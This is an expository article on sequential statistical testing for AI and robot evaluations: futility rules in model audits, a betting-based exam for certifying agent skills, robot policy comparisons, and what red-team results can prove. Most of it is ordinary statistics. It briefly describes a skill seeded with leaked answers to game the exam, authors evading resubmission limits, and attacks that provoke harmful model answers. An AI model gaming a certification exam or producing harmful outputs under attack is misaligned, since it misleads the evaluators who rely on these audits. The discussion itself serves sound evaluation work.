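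Changing the model partway through an audit causes a different problem, because the auditor may underestimate the new version's chance of passing. Suppose a model makes 12 errors in the first 100 items, and the developer then fixes a fault and lowers its error rate to 3%. If the auditor assumes the design alternative of 5% for the remaining items, the calculated chance of passing is 17%, and the auditor stops. The repaired model would pass about 60% of the time, even with the old version's 12 errors counted.

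Continuing the same count is no better, because the total mixes results from two models and a certificate would describe neither. If a model with a 3% error rate answers the first 120 items and an update then raises its error rate to 12%, the audit certifies the updated model more than a third of the time. If the updated model were tested on its own, it would pass less than 1% of the time. The 5% limit on false certification holds only if the auditor tests one model from start to finish.

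It is safer to freeze the model during the audit, and to start again on fresh items if the developer insists on changing it, because the developer may have used the old items to find the fault. The new audit should not reuse the old one's futility forecast.

Allowing restarts raises the risk of a false certificate, since a developer who may keep submitting new versions will eventually get a bad one through by luck. Two attempts at the 5% level give up to a 9.75% chance of at least one false certificate, the same as choosing freely between two doses. An auditor who expects one restart can test each version at the 2.5% level. Keeping 90% power for a version with a true error rate of 5% then takes about 300 items per version instead of 239.

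## An exam for AI agent skills with a futility margin

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an AI agent reads before it starts a task. One public directory advertises more than 276,000 of them. Some registries now list or sign a skill only after testing an agent with and without it, because many skills don't help. In SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of software-engineering skills, 92 of 98 had no significant effect.

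*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) presents an admission exam for such registries. The registry pays for every run of the agent, so it wants to stop each exam as early as it can. It also has to deal with resubmissions, because the author of a failed skill can edit a few lines and submit it again, just as a developer can repair a model and ask for a new audit.

### The paired exam

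A program generates each exam question, or variant, from a random seed, and another program grades the answers. The agent attempts every variant once with the skill and once without it, at the same time and in identical environments. The variant scores +1 if only the attempt with the skill passes, −1 if only the attempt without it passes, and 0 if both attempts have the same result. The average score is the skill's lift, or how much it adds to the pass rate. Both attempts use the same variant, so an unusually hard one does not count against the skill.

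The null hypothesis is that the lift is no more than an admission margin, which Chettupalli and Dingari set to zero in their live exams. This hypothesis has to hold for every variant, whatever happened on the earlier ones. Suppose a single coin toss before the exam decides whether all variants score +1 or all score −1. The lift is zero on average, but a useless skill would pass half the time, since a run of wins would continue to the end. To rule this out, the registry must keep the variants independent, for example by not letting the agent remember earlier ones.

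The attempts without the skill must also be recent. In one simulation, the registry reused such attempts from before the agent's underlying model improved. Useless skills then passed 65% to 99% of the time, depending on the test, even under the statistically valid ones.

The registry first records a fingerprint of the skill, and the examiner then commits to a secret number. The software later combines that number with a public random number that did not exist at the time of the commitment, and the result determines the variants. This prevents the skill's author from writing it to fit the variants and the examiner from choosing variants that favour it.

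### Betting against the null hypothesis

Chettupalli and Dingari measure the evidence for a skill as winnings in a betting game. The examiner starts with one unit of money and bets before each variant that the skill will help. If Dᵢ is the score on variant i and δ is the admission margin, the wealth after n variants is

Kₙ = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m)), where Xᵢ = (1 + Dᵢ)/2 and m = (1 + δ)/2.

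The examiner must choose each λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the result. In the first live exams, λ could be at most one half. With λ at one half and δ at zero, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.25, a loss by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

If a skill is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the expected wealth after the next variant equals the current wealth, and if the skill is harmful, the expected wealth is lower. The wealth is therefore an e-process, because under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most one no matter when the examiner stops.

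The skill passes when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, under which such a process has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose the examiner stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The expected wealth is still at most one. If the wealth reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those cases alone would push the average above one. This argument holds however often the examiner checks the wealth, with or without a planned schedule.

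With bets of one half, 14 wins in a row raise the wealth to 22.7, but ten raise it only to 9.3. A benchmark with ten paired tasks per skill therefore could not certify any skill this way, however good.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is a bet of the same kind. In the running audit, let X be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and let m be 0.90, the accuracy of a model at the limit. A constant bet of 5/9 then multiplies the wealth by 1.056 after a correct answer and by 0.5 after an error, the same factors as in the likelihood ratio.

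The wealth can reach the certification threshold of 20 after 56 items at the earliest, if the model answers all of them correctly. For a model with a 5% error rate, the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.0167 per item, so it takes about 179 items on average to reach the required 2.996. An exact calculation shows that about half of such models pass by item 139. If the error rate is 10%, the wealth tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that it never reaches 20, in which case the audit does not end.

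### Why a test of power one needs another way to stop

Statisticians call this a test of power one because it is certain to reject a false null hypothesis given enough observations. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) describes it as Wald's test with β set to zero. The lower threshold, β/(1 − α), is then also zero, and the likelihood ratio never reaches it. The test therefore never accepts the null hypothesis, and if it doesn't reject, it ends in practice when the tester runs out of observations.

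Whether a model that meets the limit is eventually certified depends on the bet. The running audit's bet suits a model with a 5% error rate, and the wealth grows on average only if the error rate is below 7.2%. A model with an 8% error rate meets the limit, but its chance of ever being certified is about 40%. An auditor can fix this by adapting the bets as results arrive, or by dividing the starting money among bets of different sizes. Chettupalli and Dingari used the second method, a mixture, in their later exams.

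To limit how often a good model fails, the auditor places a second bet, against the claim that the model is good enough. Giving up when the wealth from the first bet looks too low would not raise the false certification rate, since no futility rule does, but it would put no limit on how often a good model fails.

In the running audit, the second bet, called a reverse e-process, is against the claim that the error rate is 5% or less. Each error doubles the bet's wealth, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.947. The auditor stops for futility when the wealth reaches 1/β, or 10. By Ville's inequality, the audit of a model with an error rate of 5% or less has at most a 10% chance of ever stopping for futility.

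A model with a 10% error rate reaches the stop after about 111 items on average. Certification still requires the first bet to grow its wealth to 20, so the futility bound is non-binding and the false certification rate stays at or below 5%.

Here the second bet's wealth is the reciprocal of the first's, so stopping when it reaches 10 is the same as stopping when the likelihood ratio falls to 0.10. This is the safe version of Wald's lower threshold, and the Fischer–Ramdas correction can improve it. Unlike a stopping rule based on conditional power, this rule does not forecast how the audit would have ended.

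### Why the second bet needs a margin

The running audit already has a figure for a comfortably good model, but a registry has to decide how much lift is worth protecting. Chettupalli and Dingari call this the futility margin, δ_f. The second bet is

Kₙᶠ = (1 − λ₁(X₁ − m_f)) × … × (1 − λₙ(Xₙ − m_f)), with m_f = (1 + δ_f)/2,

where the second bet's λ may differ from the first's. The exam stops for futility when this wealth reaches 10.

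If the futility margin equalled the admission margin of zero, nearly all exams of useless skills would run to the cap of 600 variants. The second bet would be against any skill with a lift of zero or more, and a useless skill has a lift of exactly zero. Betting against it would be as fair as betting on it, so the wealth from the second bet would have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. Ties, the usual result with a useless skill, would leave that wealth unchanged.

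Chettupalli and Dingari set the futility margin at 5 points, half the 10-point lift they designed the exam to detect. With bets of one half, a tie now multiplies the second wealth by 1.0125, a loss by 1.2625 and a win by 0.7625. A skill that makes no difference on any variant therefore fails after 186 ties. In simulations, the margin cut the average exam length for a useless skill from 570 variants to 362.

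If a skill adds 5 points or more, the second bet wrongly stops its exam at most 10% of the time. A skill that adds 3 points also helps, but the exam will probably stop it for futility. With a 10-point margin, an exam of only ties would end after 94 variants, but the 10% limit would protect only skills that add at least 10 points. The margin doesn't affect false certification, so the registry is choosing between shorter exams and certifying more small improvements.

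### Which skills passed

For the first live exams, Chettupalli and Dingari wrote both the tasks and the skills. One task was to find the client with the most server errors in a log that followed unusual house conventions. The other was to calculate revenue from a list of orders, some of which were internal tests marked by an undocumented code. For each task they wrote one skill that explained the conventions correctly, one that explained them wrongly, and a placebo with general advice. The log task also had a "leak", the placebo plus the answers to 300 public examples. These are the results with Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5:

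| Task and skill | Variants used | Passes with skill | Passes without | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, placebo | 209 | 12 | 11 | Futility |
| Logs, leaked answers | 191 | 12 | 12 | Futility |
| Logs, wrong rules | 150 | 9 | 11 | Futility |
| Logs, correct rules | 28 | 28 | 0 | Admitted |
| Orders, placebo | 209 | 98 | 97 | Futility |
| Orders, wrong rules | 26 | 1 | 10 | Futility |
| Orders, correct rules | 52 | 52 | 26 | Admitted |

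Both successful exams were as short as the bets allowed. The registry lowers alpha from exam to exam to limit the expected share of useless skills among those it admits. The correct log skill took the fourth exam, where alpha was 0.24%, so its wealth had to reach about 420. Each win multiplied the wealth by 1.25, which gives 414 after 27 straight wins and 517 after 28, so the skill needed 28. The correct order skill, in the third exam, needed a wealth of about 265. It took 52 variants because the agent passed half of them without help, and those ties left the wealth unchanged. With the mixture of bets that Chettupalli and Dingari adopted later, the same results would have been enough after 11 variants for the log skill and 18 for the order skill.

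The wrong order rules failed after nine losses and 17 ties, which took the second wealth just past 10. This showed that the lift was below 5 points. An exact test afterwards found strong evidence of harm, but the exam itself could not certify harm because its upper limit on the lift was still 16.6 points. A registry that wants to label skills as harmful needs a separate test.

Chettupalli and Dingari repeated these exams with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia, and every decision was the same. They then tested three skills that other people had published, on citations, news style and software commit messages. All three passed with both models, after 11 to 72 variants. One placebo, which gave general advice on news writing, also passed with both models. That certification was correct, because the agent did pass more often with the placebo, and the exam certifies that a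 text helps, whatever the reason. Chettupalli and Dingari suspect that the advice prompted the models to apply conventions they had already learned.

The final exams used arithmetic questions from a generator written at Google DeepMind. Three published maths skills all failed, with lifts between −2.9 and −19.6 points. These results are the more informative test of the refusals, because Chettupalli and Dingari did not design the questions. They have not yet shown the exam admitting a skill on independently built tasks.

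Two exams with Nemotron ran to the cap of 600 variants without reaching either threshold. One was a placebo for the citation task, with 471 passes against 457 without it. The other was a maths skill that Chettupalli and Dingari had written to do harm by recommending false shortcuts, but it raised the pass rate by 5.7 points. Nemotron ran out of space for its answer 35% of the time without the skill and 1% of the time with it, so even bad shortcuts helped the model to finish.

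The registry did not admit the shortcut skill, but the verdict was inconclusive. When Chettupalli and Dingari randomly resampled the exam's results, the skill passed within 600 variants in 18% of replays and within 2,000 in 81%. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the observed lift were the true one. The same skill had lowered Haiku's pass rate by 30 points, and the cap had been set from those results.

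### Retakes

A useless skill has about a 2.7% chance of passing one exam at the 5% level, because Ville's inequality is conservative and the exam ends at 600 variants. In simulations, an author who resubmitted such a skill got it admitted within five attempts 12.7% of the time and within 20 attempts 42.4% of the time. Each exam was valid, but the procedure did not limit the error rate across repeated attempts.

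Halving alpha covers a single retake, but an author who can resubmit without limit calls for a schedule that never runs out. Chettupalli and Dingari give attempt k an alpha of

α_k = 0.05 × k^(−1.6)/2.286.

This comes to 2.19% for the first attempt, 0.72% for the second and 0.38% for the third, and the total over all attempts is 5%. The chance that any useless version ever passes is therefore at most 5%, however many attempts the author makes and however they use the earlier results. In the simulation with 20 resubmissions, the useless skill was admitted 2.4% of the time instead of 42.4%.

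Every exam that starts uses up an attempt, even if nobody finishes it. Otherwise an author could abandon an exam that was going badly and start again at the same alpha. The registry also has to detect resubmissions by author, task and text similarity, but an author can get around this by submitting under a new name.

In the running audit, the first attempt now needs a wealth of 46 instead of 20. A model with a 5% error rate takes about 229 items on average to reach 46, compared with 179 to reach 20. It takes about 295 items on a second attempt and about 516 on a twentieth. The number of items increases slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the wealth required.

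Chettupalli and Dingari prove that if the rules of every exam are fixed in advance, an honest developer's successful exam must take extra items on average. Apart from small constants, the minimum extra is the entropy of the number of attempts, a measure of how unpredictable that number is, divided by the evidence each item provides. Suppose each version a developer submits has a one-in-three chance of being the first good one. The entropy is then 1.91, and dividing it by the running audit's 0.0167 of evidence per item gives at least 114 extra items. A schedule reaches this minimum when it gives each attempt a share of alpha equal to the chance that an honest developer will need exactly that many attempts.

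In a registry that has already run 50 exams, the rule that limits useless admissions usually requires a lower alpha than the retake schedule does, so protecting against retakes makes the exam almost no harder to pass. The low alpha itself makes it considerably harder. In one simulation, a skill with a 10-point lift had a 72% chance of passing in a registry's 50th exam, but only 55% in its 2,000th.

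Failed versions also account for most of the testing. With three attempts per skill on average, the simulated registry used 758 variants to test the useless versions and 470 to test the helpful one. The total therefore depends heavily on how early the futility rule stops a bad version.

If the model has not changed, an auditor who abandoned an audit can reopen it instead of starting again. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) explain in *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* that the evidence from successive studies of the same claim can be multiplied, even if the decision to run the next study depended on the results of the last one. Suppose the auditor stopped the running audit at a wealth of 0.10. Continuing from there on fresh items keeps false certification at 5%, but a model with a 5% error rate takes about 317 more items on average, because the wealth has to grow 200-fold. Starting again from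 a wealth of one would take about 179 items, but would give a bad model a second chance to be certified.

This does not work for an edited model, because multiplying the evidence for two versions tests the claim that neither is good enough. Rejecting that claim would not show that the new version is good enough.

### Reverse bets in drug trials and the power they cost

Two other papers from 2026 use the same pair of bets to monitor drug trials. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (Kojima, 2026) covers small cancer trials that compare a response rate with a fixed benchmark. One likelihood ratio measures the evidence that the drug beats an unacceptable rate, and its inverse measures the evidence that the drug falls short of a worthwhile rate. Stopping for futility when the inverse reaches 1/β again limits the chance of abandoning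 a worthwhile drug to β.

Kojima also describes a tuned version for trials with planned interim analyses, which calculates both thresholds to meet the target error rates for that schedule. In a simulated trial of up to 40 patients, with benchmarks of 20% and 40%, it used an average of 17.1 patients when the drug was ineffective, compared with 19.2 to 20.4 for three established designs. It found a worthwhile drug 84% of the time, compared with 88–89% for the others.

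Tuning removes the protection against unplanned looks. When Kojima applied the tuned version to a published breast cancer trial, the futility setting was β = 0.82, so the trial would stop once the evidence favoured the lower benchmark by a factor of only 1.22. Ville's inequality then guarantees only that the probability of a false failure is at most 82%, so the investigators have to rely on the calculations for the planned looks.

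Sokolova and Sokolov compare two ways of stopping a trial whose drug has a real but unimportant effect. In their simulation, the drug raised the response rate by 3 percentage points, the smallest benefit that mattered was 10 points, and each group had up to 300 patients. A reverse bet with a 10% error rate stopped 53.5% of the trials. The other rule stopped only 14.2%, because it waited for a 95% confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often it is checked, to exclude a 10-point benefit. Part of the gap comes from the rules' different error rates, but the reverse bet also tests the futility claim directly.

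A bet that is valid at any stopping time certifies fewer good treatments and models than a test built for a known schedule. In Sokolova and Sokolov's main simulation, with 20 looks and 200 patients per group, the bet detected a 15-point benefit 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a group sequential design. The bet's false positive rate was 1.2%, less than half the 2.5% allowed.

They also report that the advantage reverses when the investigators look after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the bet and only 10% for the group sequential design. This comparison is probably unreliable, since the group sequential design also had a false positive rate of 4.3% after an adjustment meant to bring it to 2.5%. By the usual normal approximation, looking continuously should raise the final threshold from about 2.15 to only 2.24 and leave the power near 86%. The discrepancy probably arises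 because the approximation doesn't hold for the first few patients. The practical advantage of the bet is that nobody has to recalculate anything when the schedule changes.

The running audit shows a similar loss. An auditor who uses the likelihood-ratio bet and stops at item 239 certifies a model with a 5% error rate about 79% of the time, even without a futility rule. The fixed plan certifies the same model 91% of the time with the same number of items.

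Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, also report that their tests have substantially more power than betting methods when the sample size is fixed. Betting tests have to remain valid for a wider range of data, including data in which each result may depend on the earlier ones.

Chettupalli and Dingari compared methods after adjusting them to have the same power. For 80% power against a 10-point lift, a fixed exam takes 137 variants, while a betting exam averages 148 if the skill helps and 227 if it is useless. For 95% power, the fixed exam takes 239, and the betting exam averages 167 for a helpful skill and 313 for a useless one. The betting exam saves variants on helpful skills when the registry requires high power, but it takes longer than a fixed exam to fail a useless one, even with the futility margin.

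For simple pass-or-fail results, Wald's test used fewer variants than either, averaging 96 for a helpful skill and 76 for a useless one at 80% power. But it can't handle graded scores or a margin above zero.

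## Comparing robot policies under a fixed trial budget

A registry can run 600 computer-graded variants overnight, but a robot lab cannot, because someone has to reset the scene after every trial, for example by putting a towel back on the table. Robot evaluations usually stop at between 10 and 60 trials. With so few, an evaluator has to decide beforehand on the maximum number of trials and how many are worth running to avoid failing a good robot.

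### Three actions and a price

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares two robot policies at a time. A policy is the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, and imitation learning trains it on recorded human demonstrations. Each trial ends in success or failure. The null hypothesis is that the new policy succeeds no more often than the old one.

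After each pair of trials, one per policy, the evaluator can continue, reject the null hypothesis or accept it. Rejecting it means declaring the new policy better. Accepting it requires evidence that the old policy is better, which the evaluator gets by running the same test with the policies swapped, so acceptance is a finding rather than a futility stop. If the evaluator reaches the trial cap without rejecting or accepting the null hypothesis, the verdict is inconclusive.

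The ideal stopping rule minimises

expected trials + c × β,

while keeping the false positive rate at or below alpha and the number of trials at or below the cap. Here β is the false failure rate and c is its price in trials. With c at 200, lowering β by one percentage point is worth two extra trials. Suppose a trial takes ten minutes and a lab reckons that missing a better policy wastes an eight-hour day. Its price is 48.

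Snyder and colleagues average both terms over the possible sizes of the improvement. They can't use the worst case, because an improvement can always be so small that the test has almost no chance of finding it.

At an extremely high price, the number of trials hardly matters and the best rule approaches the most powerful fixed-size test. At a price near zero, the best rule is to run no trials and declare the new policy better at random 5% of the time. This respects the limit on false positives but doesn't help compare the policies.

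### Working backwards from the cap

The standard way to find such a rule is to work backward from the last trial, after which no decision remains. For example, an evaluator might audit a single policy that they consider equally likely to be good, with a 95% success rate, or bad, with a 60% success rate. The audit runs at most ten trials, and the policy passes if it fails at most one. A bad policy then passes 4.6% of the time and a good one 91.4%. A second failure rules out a pass, so the evaluator only needs to decide when to stop after one failure.

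Suppose that rejecting a good policy counts as a loss of 25 trials, and that the policy has failed once in nine trials. It is 83% likely to be good, so giving up now has an expected loss of 25 × 0.83 = 20.8 trials. Running the tenth trial has an expected loss of only 2.0 trials: the trial itself, plus 25 times the 4% chance that a good policy fails it. The evaluator should therefore run the tenth trial.

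One trial earlier, after one failure in eight, the policy is 76% likely to be good, and giving up has an expected loss of 18.9. The expected loss from continuing is one trial plus the expected loss from whatever comes next, which the evaluator has just worked out for the case of a success. The total is 3.7, so continuing is again better.

With a penalty of 25 for giving up on a good policy, the evaluator gives up if either of the first two trials fails. After one failure in two trials, the policy is only 17% likely to be good, so giving up has an expected loss of 4.1, compared with 4.6 for continuing. After one failure in three, the expected loss is 6.0 for giving up and 5.1 for continuing, so the evaluator continues. With a penalty of 50, continuing has the lower expected loss even when the first trial fails, so the evaluator always waits for a second failure.

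| | Price 25 | Price 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Good policies that fail the audit | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Average trials, good policy | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Average trials, bad policy | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Bad policies that pass | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Doubling the penalty for rejecting a good policy makes testing continue longer before it stops for futility, and most of the extra trials go to bad policies. When the penalty is below about 13.5, the best plan is to reject every policy without testing it.

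The futility rules for the running audit also imply how many extra items are worth testing to avoid a false failure. The conditional power rule with gamma at 0.80 stops after 12 errors in 100 items. If error rates of 5% and 10% were equally likely at the start, the model now has a 2.8% chance of being the good one, with the 5% rate, and a good model would still pass 17% of the time. Continuing would therefore prevent a false failure in about one of 210 such audits, and would take about 51 more items per audit. That is worth doing only if avoiding one false failure justifies testing about 11,000 more items. Being able to stop later lowers that figure, though probably not below a few thousand.

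### Computing the rule forwards

Snyder and colleagues compute their test, STEP, by first fixing the schedule of false positives and then working forwards from trial one. Working backwards would require a belief about how likely each pair of success rates is, but the limit on false positives has to hold for the worst pair, whatever that belief is.

With alpha at 5% and a cap of 500 trials, each trial raises the permitted error by a constant 0.01 percentage points. For each trial, the researchers use a linear program (an optimisation under linear constraints) to find as many pairs of success counts as possible at which to declare the new policy better. The total chance of a false positive must stay within the error released so far, which they check at about 100 success rates that the two policies might share. They do all of this before the first trial.

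The schedule for releasing error takes the place of an explicit price per trial. Releasing more error early would end easy comparisons sooner but weaken the test on hard ones. Snyder and colleagues chose the even schedule as a reasonable default and think a better one may exist.

### What the robots showed

The table gives the results of STEP on real robots and, in the last three rows, in simulation. Trial counts are per policy. Alpha was 5% on the real robots and 1% for each simulated task.

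| Comparison | Observed success rates | Cap | Trials until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| The same, with a higher cap | 56% and 92% | 500 | 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| The same, with a higher cap | 28% and 80% | 500 | 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | None |
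| Carrot on a plate, the models Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | None |
| Spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The researchers had already run 50 trials of each policy on the towel and spill tasks, and they applied the test to the recorded results. More than half of those trials were unnecessary.

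STEP needed 392 trials per policy for the three simulated tasks, out of a possible 1,500. Two established sequential methods needed 554 and 578, which is the basis for the paper's claim that STEP uses up to 32% fewer trials. Those figures come from a single, lucky sequence of results. When the researchers generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates, STEP averaged 499 trials against 606 and 672, or 18% to 26% fewer. One of the established methods, a betting test that needs no cap on trials, stopped sooner than STEP on the easiest comparisons and later on the close ones.

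The researchers also made each test in the simulated comparison stricter than necessary. To show that one model was better on all three tasks, they divided a 3% error rate into three tests at 1%. But if the model is not better on one of the tasks, a false claim that it is better on all three requires a false positive on that task. Each test could therefore have run at 3% without raising the overall error rate above 3%, and would have finished sooner.

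### Giving credit for part of the task

Under binary scoring, a robot that clears most of a counter but drops the last plate scores the same as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) keeps the earlier objective, including its penalty for false failures, but lets a trial's score be any number from 0 to 1. Its test, N-SCORE, uses a bet like the one in the skill exam, but the bet wins or loses more when the gap between the two policies' scores is larger.

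The replay used a large study that compared policies trained on many tasks and then refined on one against policies trained on that task alone from scratch. There were five tasks in simulation, with 200 trials per policy, and five on real robots, with 50. The original study divided each task into equally weighted steps to give partial credit.

| Scoring | Trials used in simulation, of 2,000 | Trials used on real robots, of 500 |
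|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, four sequential tests | 1,280 to 1,510 | 376 to 426 |
| Partial credit, two sequential tests | 598 to 604 | 260 to 286 |

Stopping early saved about 25% to 35% of the simulated trials and 15% to 25% of the real ones. Partial credit raised the savings to about 70% in simulation and 45% on real robots. In one simulated task, emptying vegetables from a container, STEP needed 154 trials per policy with success alone, while N-SCORE needed 38 with partial credit. In two real-robot tasks, no test reached a decision within 50 trials with success alone, but 36 or fewer were enough with partial credit.

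Graded scores can reveal a difference between two policies in fewer trials than yes-or-no scores, partly because they vary no more at the same average, and usually less. The difference itself can also be larger with graded scores. The trials stay the same, so the extra information takes very little extra work.

Scoring partial credit changes the question. A policy can get further through a task on average and still finish it less often, for instance if it handles the first five steps reliably but always fails the sixth. An evaluator who plans to deploy the robot may care only about finished tasks, and should then treat a win on partial credit as evidence about progress, not completion.

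One simulated task, turning an object upside down, stayed undecided under every test and every kind of score. With partial credit, this task took 200 of the 299 trials per policy that N-SCORE needed across all five tasks. N-SCORE has no futility rule, so an undecided comparison always runs to the cap. The obvious addition is a second bet against a worthwhile improvement, as in the skill exam.

*AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential tests of this kind from pairs of policies to rankings of several.

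### Why near-ties exhaust any budget

It takes a very large number of trials to distinguish two policies with nearly equal success rates, and no stopping rule avoids this. Suppose the usual action in some task succeeds half the time, and a proposed replacement succeeds with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, where γ is small. The tester wants to know which of the two it is.

With the margin γ at 10 points, the success rates are 60% and 40%. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5, which adds 0.405 to the score (the ratio's logarithm), and each failure subtracts the same amount. If the action is good, successes outnumber failures by 20 in every 100 trials on average, so the score gains 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081 per trial. With γ at 2 points, each result moves the score by only 0.080 and successes outnumber failures by only 4 in 100, so the gain is 0.0032 per trial, 25 times less. The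 gain per trial is roughly 8γ² because the size of each step and the excess of successes over failures both shrink with the margin. The number of trials needed therefore grows as 1/γ².

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, turn this into a lower bound on how much real evidence an audit must collect. They study agents that plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. Before the agent follows the world model's advice, an auditor checks the relevant prediction against the real environment. The auditor wants to approve good advice with probability at least 1 − δ and bad advice with probability at most δ. In the two-sided case above, any such audit has to allow for at least

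n ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ) / (16γ²)

real observations, where kl(1 − δ, δ) = (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ). The proof covers audits that choose their next observation in light of earlier ones, and audits that stop early. With δ at 5%, the numerator is 2.65.

| Margin γ | Lower bound | Wald's test, approximate average | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 17 | 33 | 65 |
| 2 points | 415 | 828 | about 1,690 |

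The bound is about half of what Wald's test achieves, mainly because the proof rounds 8γ² up to 16γ² to keep the algebra simple. All three columns grow about 25-fold when the margin shrinks to a fifth of its size. In their experiment, Zhu and colleagues found the smallest sample that gave 90% power at each of 13 margins between 2 and 20 points. That sample size scaled as the margin to the power of −2.014.

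A smaller margin requires more observations, but an auditor can sometimes use one audit for many decisions. With the margin at 8 points, Zhu and colleagues checked eight predictions of a world model once, using 83 observations each (664 in total), and relied on the result for 200 later decisions. A fresh audit for every decision would have taken 350,400 observations, partly because each audit must be stricter when there are 200 chances to go wrong. The reduction depends on all 200 decisions relying on the same eight predictions, in an environment that stays the same.

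The running audit has the same problem. To certify models with a 7.5% error rate as reliably as those at 5%, the auditor would need about 1,105 items instead of 239.

### Choosing the cap

The carrot comparisons were near-ties with a cap of 100 trials per policy. If the observed rates were the true ones, a fixed test of that size would have had a 38% chance of detecting the effect of the distracting objects and a 35% chance of detecting OpenVLA's advantage, so from the start the evaluation was more likely than not to end without a verdict.

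Reaching 80% power would have taken about 350 trials per policy for the first comparison and 390 for the second, by the normal approximation. Snyder and colleagues estimated about 500, presumably because they cut off Wald's test at the cap, which reduces its power somewhat. They note that 500 is about ten times what robotics researchers normally run.

The trial cap should be based on the smallest difference in success rate that would change a decision. If two policies each succeed about half the time, detecting a gap of 20 points with 90% power takes about 105 trials per policy. A gap of 10 points takes about 430, and a gap of 5 points about 1,700. A lab that can run only 50 trials per policy can reliably detect a gap of about 30 points, and should say so before it starts.

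Setting a high cap adds some trials to easy comparisons, but not many. In the simulated replays, raising the cap from 50 to 500 increased the average number of trials per policy from 19 to 28 in the towel comparison and from 14 to 21 in the spill comparison. A cap that is too low is harder to fix, because the schedule has released the whole 5% allowance by the time the evaluator reaches the cap, and further trials would need their own allowance. The cap should therefore be the largest number of trials the lab is willing to run for a close result, even if that is far more than it expects to use.

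### Approving a landing controller on posterior odds

An evaluator can also decide when to stop based on the probability that the robot is good enough, without setting a price or a schedule. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies this to programs that land a simulated aircraft. A landing counts as safe if position, speed, pitch and landing-leg contact are all within limits, and at least 95% of landings must be safe.

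The test starts from a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, and updates it after every landing. It approves the controller when the probability that the controller meets the requirement reaches 95%, rejects it when that probability falls to 5%, and otherwise continues. It allows no decision before 30 landings and ends after at most 100.

The test covered twelve controllers saved at different stages of training. Nine were rejected within 32 landings. Two reached the cap without a verdict. One of these two landed safely about 96% of the time, but its probability of meeting the requirement was only 57%. The remaining controller was approved, reportedly after 74 landings. That number does not fit the stated rule, because under a uniform prior, approval within 100 landings can come only after 58 landings with no failures or 92 with one.

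If the prior describes the controllers that people submit, the 95% threshold ensures that at least 95% of the approved ones meet the requirement, however often the evaluator checks the results. But a uniform prior gives each controller only a one-in-twenty chance of meeting the requirement before testing, which may be far too low for a mature product or far too high for a very early one.

Under this rule, an inadequate controller can have more than a 5% chance of approval. For example, a controller that lands safely just under 95% of the time reaches 58 clean landings, or 92 with one failure, in about 7.8% of audits. A higher cap would give it more chances to pass. Jiang and Yang did not run repeated simulations to measure how often their rule approves bad controllers, and they leave that for later work.

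They also leave out false failures, arguing that approving an unsafe controller is worse. But a controller that lands safely 99% of the time is not approved within 100 landings about 21% of the time, and one at 97%, which also meets the requirement, is not approved about 72% of the time. Most of these unsuccessful audits reach the cap without a verdict. An evaluator who counted them as a loss would want a higher cap, or a requirement further below the performance of the controllers worth having.

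## Audits that search for failures and find none

Some audits, like AgentAssay's, start from the claim that the model is good enough and look for evidence against it. Red teams, testers who attack an AI system to provoke harmful behaviour, do the same. Alpha then limits how often a good model fails the audit, and beta is the chance of missing a bad one.

Suppose the auditor in the running audit reverses the test and fails a model only if it makes 19 or more errors in 239 items. The audit then fails a model with a 5% error rate about 3% of the time and misses a model with a 10% error rate 12% of the time. If the money runs out at item 100, a good model is even less likely to fail, because stopping early can only remove rejections. But a model with a 10% error rate makes 19 errors in its first 100 items less than one time in 200, so the chance of missing it rises from 12% to more than 99%,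 and it normally stays in use.

### What a clean result is worth

A search that finds nothing is evidence for the model only if it would probably have found a failure in a bad one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without one. By the same calculation, 100 clean prompts rule out only harm rates of 3% or more. The tester can stop at any point without invalidating the calculation, because a bad model is no more likely to get through 100 prompts without a harmful answer when the tester had planned to run 300.

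Auditing for rare harms takes far more prompts. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all of them is 77% as probable for a model with a harm rate of 0.1% as for one with a rate of 0.05%, so it does little to distinguish the two.

A skilled attack can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack works on an unsafe model 90% of the time and on a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack works 90% of the time on both, its failure is not evidence. Red-teaming reports often give only the success rate, which does not distinguish these two attacks.

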